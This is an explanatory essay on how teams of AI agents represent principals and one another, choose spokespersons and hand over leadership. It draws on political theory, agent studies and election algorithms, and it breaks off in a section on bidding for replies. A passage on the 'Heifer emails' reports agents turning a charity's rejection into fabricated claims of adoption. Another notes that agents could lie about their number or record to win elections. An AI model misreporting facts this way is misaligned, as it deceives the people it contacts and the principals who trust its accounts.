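# How groups of AI agents represent one another, delegate and defer when they deal with people

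## Groups of AI agents and the people they work for

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools, such as a web search, an email account or a payment service. Most current agents choose each step with a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The software around the model gives it a description of the situation and a list of available tools. The model selects a tool, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or somebody stops it.

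A chatbot that only answers questions falls outside this definition, though many products are hard to classify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products. To be included, a system had to, among other things, work from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, and change things on a computer as well as read them.

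Agents also work in groups, meaning two or more agents on a shared task, whoever built or runs them. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Suppose a traveller allows $1,500 for a trip and six agents arrange it. A coordinator talks to the traveller, draws up a plan and hands out the work. Three reviewing agents check the plan before any agent spends money. Then a flight agent buys the ticket and a hotel agent books the room. The traveller has exchanged messages only with the coordinator and may not know that the other five agents exist.

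### When an agent's user is another agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's user as "an entity, human or AI, who issues an initial request for the agent's services." Their example is a chatbot that can call on a second agent with medical knowledge. A person who asks the chatbot a medical question becomes its user, and when the chatbot passes a request to the medical agent, it becomes that agent's user. The medical agent may ask the chatbot questions in return, but that doesn't make it the chatbot's user, because the chatbot made the initial request.

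By this definition the coordinator is the flight agent's user, but not its principal. The money and the trip belong to the traveller, so the traveller is the principal of all six agents, including the five that have never heard from them. With one person and one agent, the user and the principal are usually the same person, so there is no need for separate terms. In the booking team, the flight agent takes instructions from the coordinator but spends the traveller's money, and many of the problems that can arise in such groups start with this split.

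In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 92.5% of the deployed systems mainly served people. The rest mainly served other software, including other agents. The figure is based on 67 answers from 2025. It also concerns end users, so it probably misses agents like the flight agent, which work for a coordinator inside a product that a person uses.

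### Why split the work

People usually use a group of agents to work faster and to handle more text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and an agent working alone has to run its searches more or less in sequence. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that gets around both limits. A lead agent breaks a question into parts and starts three to five subagents (agents that receive their task from another agent). Each subagent searches with its own context window and returns a condensed result, and the lead agent compiles the answer. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the group found them, while a single agent searching step by step failed. The group beat the single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, but it used about 15 times as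 much text as an ordinary chat. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the board-member question is very easy to split into parts.

Whether a group of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving groups and single agents the same computing budget. On financial analysis, groups with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, a gain of 80.8%. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of group did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. It is fairly plain from the logs that the groups divided work that one agent could easily do alone. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it, in three turns. A group had one agent research the recipe, another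 check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting.

Kim and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old. Newer models may cooperate better, but they also need less help. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from a specification. On randomly drawn tasks, letting them use subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but there too it shrank from one model generation to the next. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests and a group passed 77%. A single agent told in one extra sentence to probe the original program first passed 75%. With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% and subagents added 2 points.

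Specialised tools are another common argument for using a group of agents, and the argument is stronger for limiting access than for improving performance. Only the flight and hotel agents need the traveller's card details, and a reviewing agent can't overspend if it has no way to pay. On performance, Kim and colleagues found that tasks involving many tools tended to suffer from coordination, because dividing a fixed budget left each agent too little to work with.

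Some groups of agents exist because the agents have different owners, rather than to work faster. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported an example Google gave for its agent payment protocol. A person gives an agent only dates, a place and a budget. The agent deals with the agents of airlines and hotels, and books a flight and a hotel once it finds a combination that fits the budget. However much the traveller's agent improved, the airline would still want its own. If single agents keep gaining the advantages of teamwork, as they did in the coding study, different ownership may be the most lasting reason for agents to deal with one another.

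### How the agents connect

In the simplest arrangement, a coordinator, which many sources call an orchestrator, divides the work and assigns it to subagents. Lyu and colleagues describe this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The main agent starts a subagent with a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files but keeps its own conversation. It reports back when it finishes, and the main agent may then send it more work. The main agent has little information about the subagent's reasoning beyond what the report contains.

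In a group of peers, there is no coordinator. Every agent can message every other, and the group reaches a result by discussion. Six peers need fifteen channels, one for each pair, while a coordinator with five subagents needs five. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid, in which a coordinator directs subagents that can talk among themselves, and an independent arrangement, in which agents work in isolation and a final step joins their outputs. They expected a coordinator to catch mistakes before they spread, and found partial support for this in the logs. On a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, independent agents scored 17.2 and coordinated ones 4.4. The differences in failed tasks were far smaller, with groups failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

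The AI Village is a long-running public example of peers in a shared chat. The AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks new AI capabilities, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025 with models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer, an email account and a place in the group chat. The organisers usually post a new goal each week, such as organising an event or running a merchandise shop, and then mostly don't intervene. However, the agents need their approval before contacting people who have not written to them first. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the project as an outside observer while it grew from four agents to 27, and calls it closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. Because the members,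 goals and rules all change over time, an episode from the Village is poor evidence of how often something happens among such agents, though it is good evidence that it can happen.

When agents with different owners meet, no coordinator has authority over both sides. The booking team's flight agent acts for the traveller. If it buys from an airline's selling agent, the selling agent has a different principal and isn't part of the group, even though the two exchange messages. Agents in the same group can also have different owners. For example, the coordinator might hire its hotel agent from a travel company that built it and runs it on its own machines. That agent belongs to the group because it works on the shared task.

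Figures from 2026 suggest that groups of agents are available nearly everywhere but that deliberate use of them is still patchy. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) examined 2,853 software projects on GitHub that use AI coding tools. For each of the main tools, no more than a fifth of projects had files defining their own subagents, and most of those defined only one or two. The share of projects that use subagents must be higher, since Codex and Claude Code users can switch them on with one sentence, without creating such a file. Connections between agents with different owners also looked uncommon. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products they studied supported a common standard for connecting an agent to tools. Six supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for connecting agents to each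 other, all of them business platforms.

### Dividing, deciding and speaking

The word "orchestrator" tends to cover several jobs, including dividing work among subagents. According to Anthropic, each subagent needs an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the company's lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-industry chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

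Deciding for the group means turning several agents' judgments into one, which the coordinator may or may not do. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, a designer has to settle separately how to combine the subagents' outputs (by majority vote, say, or by weighing them), whether the coordinator can override a subagent, and when the discussion stops. For example, the booking team could go ahead whenever two of the three reviewing agents approve. A few lines of ordinary code could count the approvals, so the group's decision would come from that code rather than from an agent.

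A group's spokesperson is the agent that communicates with people on its behalf. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for software developers, describes two patterns in which a manager agent divides work among specialists. In one, the manager "keeps ownership of the reply", so the customer hears from it throughout. In the other, the manager hands the conversation to a specialist, such as a refund agent, which answers the customer directly.

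A group of agents can also give a reply without having decided on it together. In the independent arrangement that Kim and colleagues tested, the final step joins the agents' outputs into a single reply, and no part of the system compares them. A person who received that reply might well take it for the group's considered view.

In the booking team, the coordinator divides the work and speaks to the traveller. It may also make the decisions, depending on how much authority the reviewing agents' verdicts have, but the traveller can't tell this from the conversation. A coordinator may also be good at one job and bad at another. For example, it may divide up a search very well but give a misleading account of what the search found.

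### One booking, followed through

Suppose the coordinator proposes a flight with a short connection. Two reviewing agents approve the plan, but a third objects that the traveller will miss the second plane. The coordinator then writes to the traveller, "We've checked the plan and it works." Does that "we" include the agent that objected, and what would have entitled the coordinator to use it? The coordinator speaks for the team because whoever built the team set it up that way. A team could also have an order of replacements in case its spokesperson fails, or let its members bid for the role or vote on who gets it. Hearing the objection directly from the reviewing agent might have served the traveller better, or it might only have made them trust the whole team less.

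The agents need to settle their two-to-one split before they send anything. A majority vote is quick, but the objecting agent may be the only one that looked up the walking time between the gates. Perhaps the other two should defer to it, that is, adopt its judgment in place of their own. They may also have already deferred to each other, in which case their two approvals amount to one opinion.

The traveller says yes. The coordinator tells the flight agent that the traveller has approved up to $900 for the ticket, and the hotel agent that it may spend up to $750. Neither can check this with the traveller, and neither has been told the other's limit. The flight agent pays $880 for the ticket, and the hotel agent pays $740 for a non-refundable room. Each has stayed within the limit it was given, and the trip costs $1,620.

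The traveller, the company behind the coordinator, or the travel company that runs the hotel agent has to answer for the extra $120. The traveller would presumably have preferred to stop the second purchase, but they would have needed to know that the hotel agent existed, see the first payment before the second went through, and have a way to contact an agent they had never spoken to.

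## What it means for one agent to speak for others

An agent represents others when what it says or does for them counts as theirs. When the flight agent picks a flight and pays $880 for the ticket, it represents the traveller, because the purchase is the traveller's. The payment service that moves the money is a tool and represents nobody, because it has nothing to decide. Relaying or summarising a message isn't representation either. If the hotel agent reports that no room costs less than $700 and the coordinator copies that sentence to the traveller, the statement is still the hotel agent's. If the coordinator instead writes that the hotel agent found rooms expensive this week, that summary is the coordinator's own statement about the hotel agent.

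The difference is easiest to see when something goes wrong. If the coordinator garbles the hotel agent's figure, the hotel agent still hasn't misstated it. If the coordinator writes a bad summary, it has misdescribed the hotel agent, and anyone with the original report can show this. If the flight agent buys a poor ticket within its limit, the traveller is still bound by the purchase.

An agent that says "We've checked the plan and it works" could be summarizing what the reviewing agents found, or making a statement in the team's name that somebody will have to take responsibility for.

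### Authors and actors

In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of how one person's words can count as another's. He calls the person who speaks the actor and the person who owns the words the author. The actor has authority if the author had a right to do something and commissioned the actor to do it. An agreement the actor makes with authority binds the author as if the author had made it in person, but only within the limits of the commission. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the limits of the commission does so at their own risk.

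This fits the flight agent well. The traveller has a right to spend the $1,500 and has commissioned the agent to spend some of it, so an airline that sells the agent a ticket has sold the traveller a ticket.

The idea of authorisation poorly describes how agents within a team relate to one another. To authorise the coordinator, a reviewing agent would need some right of its own to pass on. It has no money, and it would suffer no consequences if the coordinator made a promise in its name. Nobody asked for its consent either, as it started work with a set of instructions in a team that already had a spokesperson.

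Hobbes held that a bridge or a hospital can't authorise anyone, but an overseer can still represent it, with authority from whoever owns or governs it. By analogy, the coordinator's authority to speak for the reviewing agents comes from the company that built the team, or from the traveller who chose to use it. In most current teams, the authority to speak for the group probably comes from people outside or above it, rather than from its members as it does in a club.

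The analogy is limited because a reviewing agent, unlike a bridge, produces findings, and a coordinator with the authority to speak can still misstate them. It is also odd to treat the traveller as the author of a statement addressed to the traveller. If "We've checked the plan" commits anyone, it more likely commits the company behind the coordinator, though whether it does so legally depends on the law of agency.

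The traveller's authorisation is even less useful when the agents have different owners. Suppose the coordinator promises that the hotel agent, which belongs to a travel company, will change the booking for free. The traveller has no power to grant free changes, so the promise binds the travel company only if that company authorised the coordinator to make it. Otherwise, the traveller relies on the promise at their own risk.

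### What else a representative might owe

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that people use the word "representation" in several ways and so judge representatives by different standards. Pitkin's basic definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, is to "make present again". Authorisation concerns how a representative gets the position, and accountability concerns what the people represented can do if the representative fails them. A representative may also resemble those people or act in their interest, but even a properly authorised representative may do neither.

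AI agents are hardly accountable to one another at present. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two senses of accountability: giving an account of what one did, and facing a penalty for doing it badly. A reviewing agent can't dismiss the coordinator, and in an ordinary setup it submits its report and never learns what the coordinator told the traveller. Penalties would be hard to arrange, but the coordinator could easily give an account by showing the reviewing agents its draft and letting them object before it goes out.

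A coordinator's resemblance to the agents it speaks for doesn't help much when it hasn't read what they have. If the whole team runs on one model, the coordinator resembles the reviewing agents more closely than any politician resembles a voter. But if it hasn't seen the walking time between the gates, it has no reason to come up with the third reviewing agent's objection by itself.

It makes little sense for the coordinator to act in the interest of the reviewing agents, because they have no stake in the trip and the interest that counts is the traveller's. The coordinator can represent their findings, so the standard for doing it well is closer to accuracy than to loyalty. The encyclopedia includes "something that is left out" among the components of nearly any representation. When the coordinator says "We've checked the plan and it works", it leaves out the objection.

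Someone can also become a representative without anyone's permission. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative by treating that person's words as the group's, or by relying on them to learn what the members want. The person may not know about the role or want it. Salkin says it gives them influence but not authorisation. Of all these ideas, this one applies most easily to AI agents. If the hotel agent emails a receptionist about a late arrival, the receptionist will probably assume it speaks for the whole party, whatever the builder intended.

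### Instructions or judgment

An older dispute concerns how much representatives should think for themselves. Delegates carry out the expressed wishes of the people who sent them, while trustees follow their own judgment of what is best. The delegate view is usually associated with James Madison. Edmund Burke took the trustee view in 1774, telling voters that a representative owed them judgment as well as hard work, and would betray them by giving up that judgment in favour of their opinion.

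Suppose the traveller asks for a morning flight under $900. The only one has a very short connection, and a direct flight leaves in the afternoon for the same price. A delegate books the morning flight and a trustee books the afternoon one. Pitkin thought both sides of the dispute were partly right, because a representative with no independence isn't really acting, and one who disregards the principal's wishes isn't representing the principal. On this view, a representative should serve the principal's interest while staying responsive to the principal's wishes, so that the principal would not normally object. Unlike Burke, a software agent can message the principal and ask. Subagents often can't, because they can ask only the coordinator.

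The choice between delegate and trustee can also arise between two agents. The coordinator may treat the reviewing agents' verdicts as advice if it can override them, or as instructions if it can't. Either way, an agent can use its judgment only within the limits of its authority. For example, a trustee with a $900 limit can't spend $950 on a flight, even if it thinks the flight is worth the price.

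The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports political scientist Andrew Rehfeld's argument that the two labels combine three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment it relies on, and how far it responds to sanctions. Separating these questions helps explain the trip that cost $1,620. Both purchasing agents did what delegates should do, but each aimed at a good result for its own part of the trip rather than for the whole. Giving them more room for judgment would not have helped unless someone had also changed their aims.

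### Whether the group has a view

A spokesperson can accurately report three members' verdicts even when the team has no verdict of its own. To have its own view, a team needs to be something like an agent itself. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit, gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the second in light of the first. Companies, courts and robots can meet these conditions, but pedestrians who happen to share a street do not, nor do villagers who cooperate on a single project. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, provided that explaining what it does requires treating it as one.

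Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the conditions with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about how they are organised settles what they would have done if there had been a life raft. A group agent has goals that outlast one situation and a procedure for pursuing them when circumstances change. A practical test for the booking team is therefore to cancel the flight and see whether an established procedure produces a new plan within the same budget. If it does, the team has at least some of what Pettit requires. If the agents work in isolation and a final step pastes their outputs together, they have almost none of it, and "we" in their reply has nothing to refer to.

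Pettit, writing about human groups, adds that members must acquiesce, meaning that they knowingly go along with the part the group gives them, even if they have no acceptable alternative. A subagent that receives only the instruction "check this connection" can hardly acquiesce, because it has no information about the team. But Pettit also accepts that a bee colony acts as a single agent although the bees have no say, and a team of AI agents could perhaps be an agent in the same way. It would still lack the members' acceptance of a spokesperson's voice as their own, which for Pettit gives the spokesperson authority in a human group. The spokesperson's authority would again have to come from the builder or the principal.

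In the simplest case, which Pettit takes from Hobbes, the group adopts one individual's voice. The spokesperson settles what the group wants and thinks by saying it, rather than reporting a view the group already held, and the members act accordingly. Pettit concedes that this may be just one individual who has got others to carry out their wishes, rather than a group agent. Many teams with a coordinator look like this, and in those teams the coordinator's "we" in effect means "I". The coordinator plans, the subagents carry out pieces of the plan, and an observer could predict nearly everything the team does from the coordinator's model and instructions.

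A group that acts more like an agent in its own right has to work out what it says from its members' judgments. Majority voting alone is not enough, because it can commit the group to contradictory conclusions, so Pettit has the members check the result for consistency and revise it. The group may then assert something that most of its members reject.

### When two out of three say "we recommend"

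Suppose a booking team splits two to one in favor of a flight with a short connection, and the coordinator writes, "We recommend this flight." List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes, and whether the sentence is true depends on which kind it reports. An aggregate attitude sums up individual ones, as a majority opinion does. If the sentence reports that, it is true, though adding "by two to one" would help. A common attitude is one that all the members share and are aware of sharing, so on this reading the sentence is false. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent, and the sentence is true in this sense if the team has a settled rule that two approvals are enough, and acts on it.

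Hobbes would have accepted the majority's voice. He argued that when a representative consists of several people, opposing votes cancel out and the remaining votes stand uncontradicted. This is reasonable when a team must decide whether to book a flight, but much less so for a question of fact, because two uninformed approvals don't cancel one informed objection. A majority vote can therefore justify saying "we recommend this flight" but not "the plan works."

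Even the defensible version is likely to mislead, because most people would probably take "we recommend" to mean that everyone agreed, the only reading on which it is false. The corporate reading also tells a traveller very little. If the coordinator has the authority to override the reviewing agents, the team could truthfully "recommend" a flight that all three had rejected. A traveller who wants to know whether to worry needs to know how many reviewers objected and why, as in "We recommend this flight, but one of three reviewers thinks the connection is too short."

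Pettit points out that speaking with authority rules out some excuses. Someone who merely reports a group's opinion can later say that they misread it, but an authorised spokesperson can't, because there was no separate group opinion to misread. The spokesperson can still say that the group has since changed its mind, unless they pledged that it wouldn't. So if the coordinator writes "we will book the direct flight instead" and the team doesn't, the coordinator can't excuse this by saying that it misunderstood the reviewing agents.

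### Agents that represent people

Agents also speak for people to other agents. The old theories of representation apply more easily here, because people can authorise a representative and object to what it says. It is still hard to say when such an agent represents its person well.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a formal criterion. An obvious standard would be a clone, an agent that says exactly what the person would have said. They find this too strict, because much of what a person writes, such as its tone, may make no difference to the decision. They also find it incomplete, because small deviations can build up as a discussion goes on. Their criterion compares outcomes:

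D = max L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here π* is how the people themselves would behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when agents represent some or all of them. The procedure τ turns what everyone says into an outcome ω, and Q(ω) is what that outcome is worth to each person. E is the expected value, L measures how far apart the two sets of values are, and the maximum is over all the procedures and valuations considered. If D is zero, the people would do equally well, on average, whether they took part themselves or sent their agents. An agent that turns a person's rambling, rude contribution into two polite sentences can easily pass this test, although it is nothing like a clone of that person.

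Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to stand in for individual people in written debates about British political questions. In each debate, three to five people each wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the people criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Using data from 2,290 participants, the researchers trained models to write the criticism a given person would have written, based on that person's opinion on the question and their opinions and criticisms on other questions. Using demographic details alone worked much worse. In one debate, a participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people away. The larger trained model produced the same warning, while the smaller one just agreed with the draft.

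When untrained models replaced one or all of the critics, the revised statements became clearly less acceptable to the people replaced. Trained models caused little or no loss. But a separate model estimated how acceptable the statements were, and the people themselves never judged them. The experiment also used only one mediator, which tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so when an agent replaced a single person, the agent's quality had little effect on the wording. A poor representative can seem as good as a better one if the person would have been ignored anyway, which is presumably why the criterion takes the worst case over many procedures.

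*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that uses this kind of representation. On the site, called Habermolt, an agent interviews its user and keeps a free-text memory of their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges the memory sufficient for. It writes a short opinion from the memory, ranks the candidate group statements and may add one of its own. The user need not be aware of any of this, but can edit the memory, the opinion and the ranking afterwards.

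Low and colleagues found that the opinions agents wrote for users from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Within a discussion, the similarity score was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The agents seem to have expressed the model's default view instead of the user's. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and varied opinions aren't necessarily faithful, so these results may be a sign of misrepresentation but don't measure it.

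Users could correct their agents as a safeguard, but they rarely did. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but a user who doesn't look at what the agent wrote can't object to it, so that user's silence doesn't test Pitkin's condition that the principal would not object. Corrections to the memory also affect only later contributions. If an agent has already repeated a mistake in twenty discussions, the user has to fix twenty opinions by hand.

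Low and colleagues also compared ways of producing a single group statement. They conclude that a statement written to be specific is more useful to a policymaker, but that agents don't recognise it as theirs. Their two judging models disagreed on the second point, which is a reason for caution about measuring representation with models. One model chose the specific statement over a plain summary as the better representation in 26% of clear verdicts, and the other did so in 87%.

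In a larger study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: they took part in a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent to one after a short interview, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Participants' average satisfaction rating out of 10 was 7.6 for taking part, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. The headline result is that sending an agent recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Based on the 10-point ratings, however, the recovery in satisfaction was closer to half.

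Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves. Some people apparently want to be in the discussion in person. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt their agent had been "steamrolled".

There was some basis for the second complaint. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. A person who wanted a 70/10/10/10 split and got 40/20/20/20, for example, would score 70 out of 100. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state figures. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also did better. This is a defect by the standard of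 equal outcomes, because two people with identical views could get different results if one had a pushier agent, and it gives everyone a reason to ask for a pushier agent.

### The Heifer emails

In October 2025 the AI Village agents made claims about an organisation that, unlike Habermolt's users, had not asked to be represented. Their goal was to reduce global poverty, so they built a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. According to Kozobarich, the anti-poverty charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all further outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, and that it had cut manual screening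 time by 90%.

The organisers' summary, AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), differs slightly, recording emails to more than 50 organisations and "zero responses", perhaps because it doesn't count automatic replies. Neither account indicates that Heifer adopted the tool.

The agents' emails described Heifer but didn't claim to speak for it. They were bad summaries, written from memory entries that were themselves summaries of a rejection. If the agents had claimed to speak for Heifer, that would have been a plain case of pretended authority, and on Hobbes's account nothing they said could have bound the charity.

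The agents did represent the Village, and they may even have done so faithfully, since their memory listed the claim as something to tell people and they told people. But a spokesperson can settle only matters that are the group's to decide, such as what it recommends or intends, because saying those things with authority makes them so. That authority doesn't extend to what a charity run by another organisation does with a piece of software. Both kinds of statement can appear in the same email under the same "we", and a reader can't tell from the wording which of them rest on evidence. The original rejection was presumably still in an inbox, and rereading it would have been enough to stop the claim.

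## Choosing a spokesperson by appointment, succession or bidding

An agent's authority to speak for a team usually comes from whoever built the team, who usually also chooses the agent. That choice doesn't determine who takes over if the agent stops working. Some builders instead let the agents compete for each reply. Agents can also vote for a leader on merit, but appointment, succession and bidding don't require a vote.

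### Appointment

To appoint a spokesperson, a designer writes the role into one agent's instructions and gives only that agent a way to message the user. The restriction on tools matters more than the instructions, because a reviewing agent that can't message the user can't contradict the spokesperson in front of them, whatever it has found.

Groups of agents usually have a central coordinator. *InconLens* (2026) describes such groups as one of the most widely used kinds in practice, and according to *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), most research systems built from specialised language-model agents rely on a central coordinator. Neither paper gives a count.

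Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, trace the design back to the conversation, which has room for only one agent on the other side. Independent agents would each have to hold a separate conversation with the customer, and peers would have to debate after every customer message before any of them could reply. A coordinator avoids both problems. It also has the plan and receives every report, so it normally has the most information about the whole trip. The designer also has only one agent's manner with people to test. Whether people prefer a single contact is a separate question.

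The drawback is that everything passes through one agent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, says that central coordinators keep planning consistent and message routing simple, but can limit a group's size and become a single point of failure. If the coordinator crashes just after the flight agent has paid for a ticket, no agent can tell the traveller that it has been bought.

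### Succession

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, because groups of ordinary computers also need a coordinator, and coordinators crash. The bully algorithm, which Hector Garcia-Molina published in 1982, gives every member a number, and the highest-numbered member still working takes over. Suppose a team has five agents, numbered 1 to 5, and agent 5, the spokesperson, crashes. Agent 2 notices when agent 5 doesn't answer its message.

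1. Agent 2 sends an election message to every agent with a higher number, that is, to 3, 4 and 5.
2. Agents 3 and 4 reply that they are running. Agent 2 drops out and waits for an announcement.
3. Agents 3 and 4 now hold elections of their own. Agent 3 writes to 4 and 5, gets a reply from 4, and drops out too. Agent 4 writes to 5.
4. No reply comes from agent 5. When the time limit runs out, agent 4 announces to all the others that it is the coordinator.
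5. Agents 1, 2 and 3 record agent 4 as the coordinator.

This takes six election messages and three replies, plus the announcement. If agent 4 crashes after replying but before announcing itself, the waiting agents time out and start a new election. If agent 5 restarts, it announces itself immediately and takes the role back, even if agent 4 was doing well.

The algorithm works only if messages arrive reliably and on time, and if a member that fails simply stops. The timing is a problem for language-model agents, since one may take two seconds to reply and another twenty minutes. If agent 5 is just busy with a long search, agent 4 may take over while agent 5 is halfway through a message to the traveller. A broken connection is worse, because if agents 1, 2 and 3 lose contact with 4 and 5, agent 3 takes over on its side of the break while agent 5 continues as spokesperson on the other.

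Raft, a later algorithm by Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout that many databases now use, deals with the broken connection by dividing time into numbered terms. The leader regularly sends the other members a short signal called a heartbeat. A member that receives none for a random interval, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, adds one to the term number, votes for itself and asks the rest for their votes. Each member has one vote per term and gives it to the first acceptable candidate that asks. To win, a candidate needs votes from a majority of the whole group, even if some members have crashed. In a group of five that means three votes, and any two sets of three must share at least one member. Since that member can't vote twice in the same term, no term can have two leaders. If the vote splits and no candidate wins, the members try again in a new term.

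Suppose agent 5 leads in term 7 when the connection breaks. Agents 1, 2 and 3 stop receiving heartbeats, and one of them, say agent 1, starts term 8 and wins with three votes. Agent 5 isn't notified and keeps acting as leader. But in Raft a decision becomes final only when a majority has stored it, and agent 5 can reach only agent 4, so it can't finalize any decisions. When the connection returns, agent 5 receives a message marked term 8 and steps down.

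So Raft guarantees at most one leader per term, which is slightly weaker than guaranteeing at most one leader at a time. The difference does little harm in a database, because an outdated leader can't make anything final. It matters more for a spokesperson, because agent 5 doesn't need a majority to send the traveller a message. A builder could stop an outdated spokesperson from sending messages by requiring majority confirmation before each one, but this would add some delay.

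Heartbeats also need adjusting for agents. Ordinary software around the model would have to send them, since no large model can be relied on to write a message every fraction of a second. The agent could then work on a long reply without appearing to have crashed. But the heartbeat would show only that the surrounding software is running, and the model could have been repeating the same failed search for an hour.

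### What an election leaves out

These algorithms ensure that the election ends, that exactly one member wins, and that all the others know which one. The winner may still be a poor spokesperson, since agent 4 won only because its number was higher than agent 3's. A designer could give the highest numbers to the most capable agents, but the bully algorithm would then amount to appointing a spokesperson and a list of deputies.

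Raft has one rule that bears on fitness: members refuse to vote for a candidate whose record of the group's decisions is less up to date than their own, so the winner always holds every decision the group made final. This would be valuable in a spokesperson. If the old coordinator promised the traveller an aisle seat, and the group stored that promise, the new coordinator will have it on record. The bully algorithm has no such rule, so the successor may have no record of the conversation it takes over.

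Neither the bully algorithm nor Raft protects against dishonesty. An agent that falsely claimed the highest number would win every bully election, and Raft's members accept a candidate's description of its own record without checking it. Both algorithms were designed for machines that fail by stopping, but language-model agents often fail while still running. The AI Village agents that told charities about Heifer's supposed use of their tool were sending and answering messages the whole time, so no heartbeat would have been missed and no election would have started.

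A team of copies also needs some way to tell its members apart, such as a number or a coin toss. Identical machines that are connected in a ring and run the same program without randomness provably can't elect a leader, because they all do the same thing at the same moment. Copies of one language model with the same instructions are in a fairly similar position, although the randomness in how models generate text would usually break the tie. In either case, the tie-breaker has nothing to do with how well the winner would speak for the group.

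### Two spokespersons at once

Suppose the booking team's coordinator loses its connection to the other agents just after the flight agent has paid $880 for a morning flight. A deputy with no record of the payment takes over and writes to the traveller, "We haven't booked anything yet. Shall we take the direct flight this afternoon?" A minute later, a message arrives from the old coordinator saying, "We've booked your morning flight."

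Both messages use "we", and the traveller can't see term numbers. Trusting the later message works here only by luck, because an outdated spokesperson can also write last. If the traveller had already said yes to the deputy, they may now have two tickets. The traveller may also send instructions to the wrong agent. If they tell the deputy to cancel the morning flight, the deputy has no record of that booking.

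If two spokespersons disagree about a fact, the traveller can ask the airline. Disagreement about what the team will do is harder to resolve, because an authorised spokesperson's word normally settles that. When two spokespersons announce different plans, the team has committed itself to both, and the traveller has no outside record to consult.

A builder can prevent much of this with ordinary code. All messages to the traveller could go through one gateway, which would reject any message with a term number older than the newest it has received. The code could also require a deputy to check for recent payments before it writes anything, and to tell the traveller that it has taken over and how far back its records go.

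### Bidding for the next reply

A team can choose a speaker for each message instead of keeping one spokesperson throughout. *Treadstone* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis platform that looks like a social-media feed, where five agents post alongside the user. One runs statistics, another draws charts, a third searches the web for context, a fourth summarises, and the fifth looks for new questions in the background.

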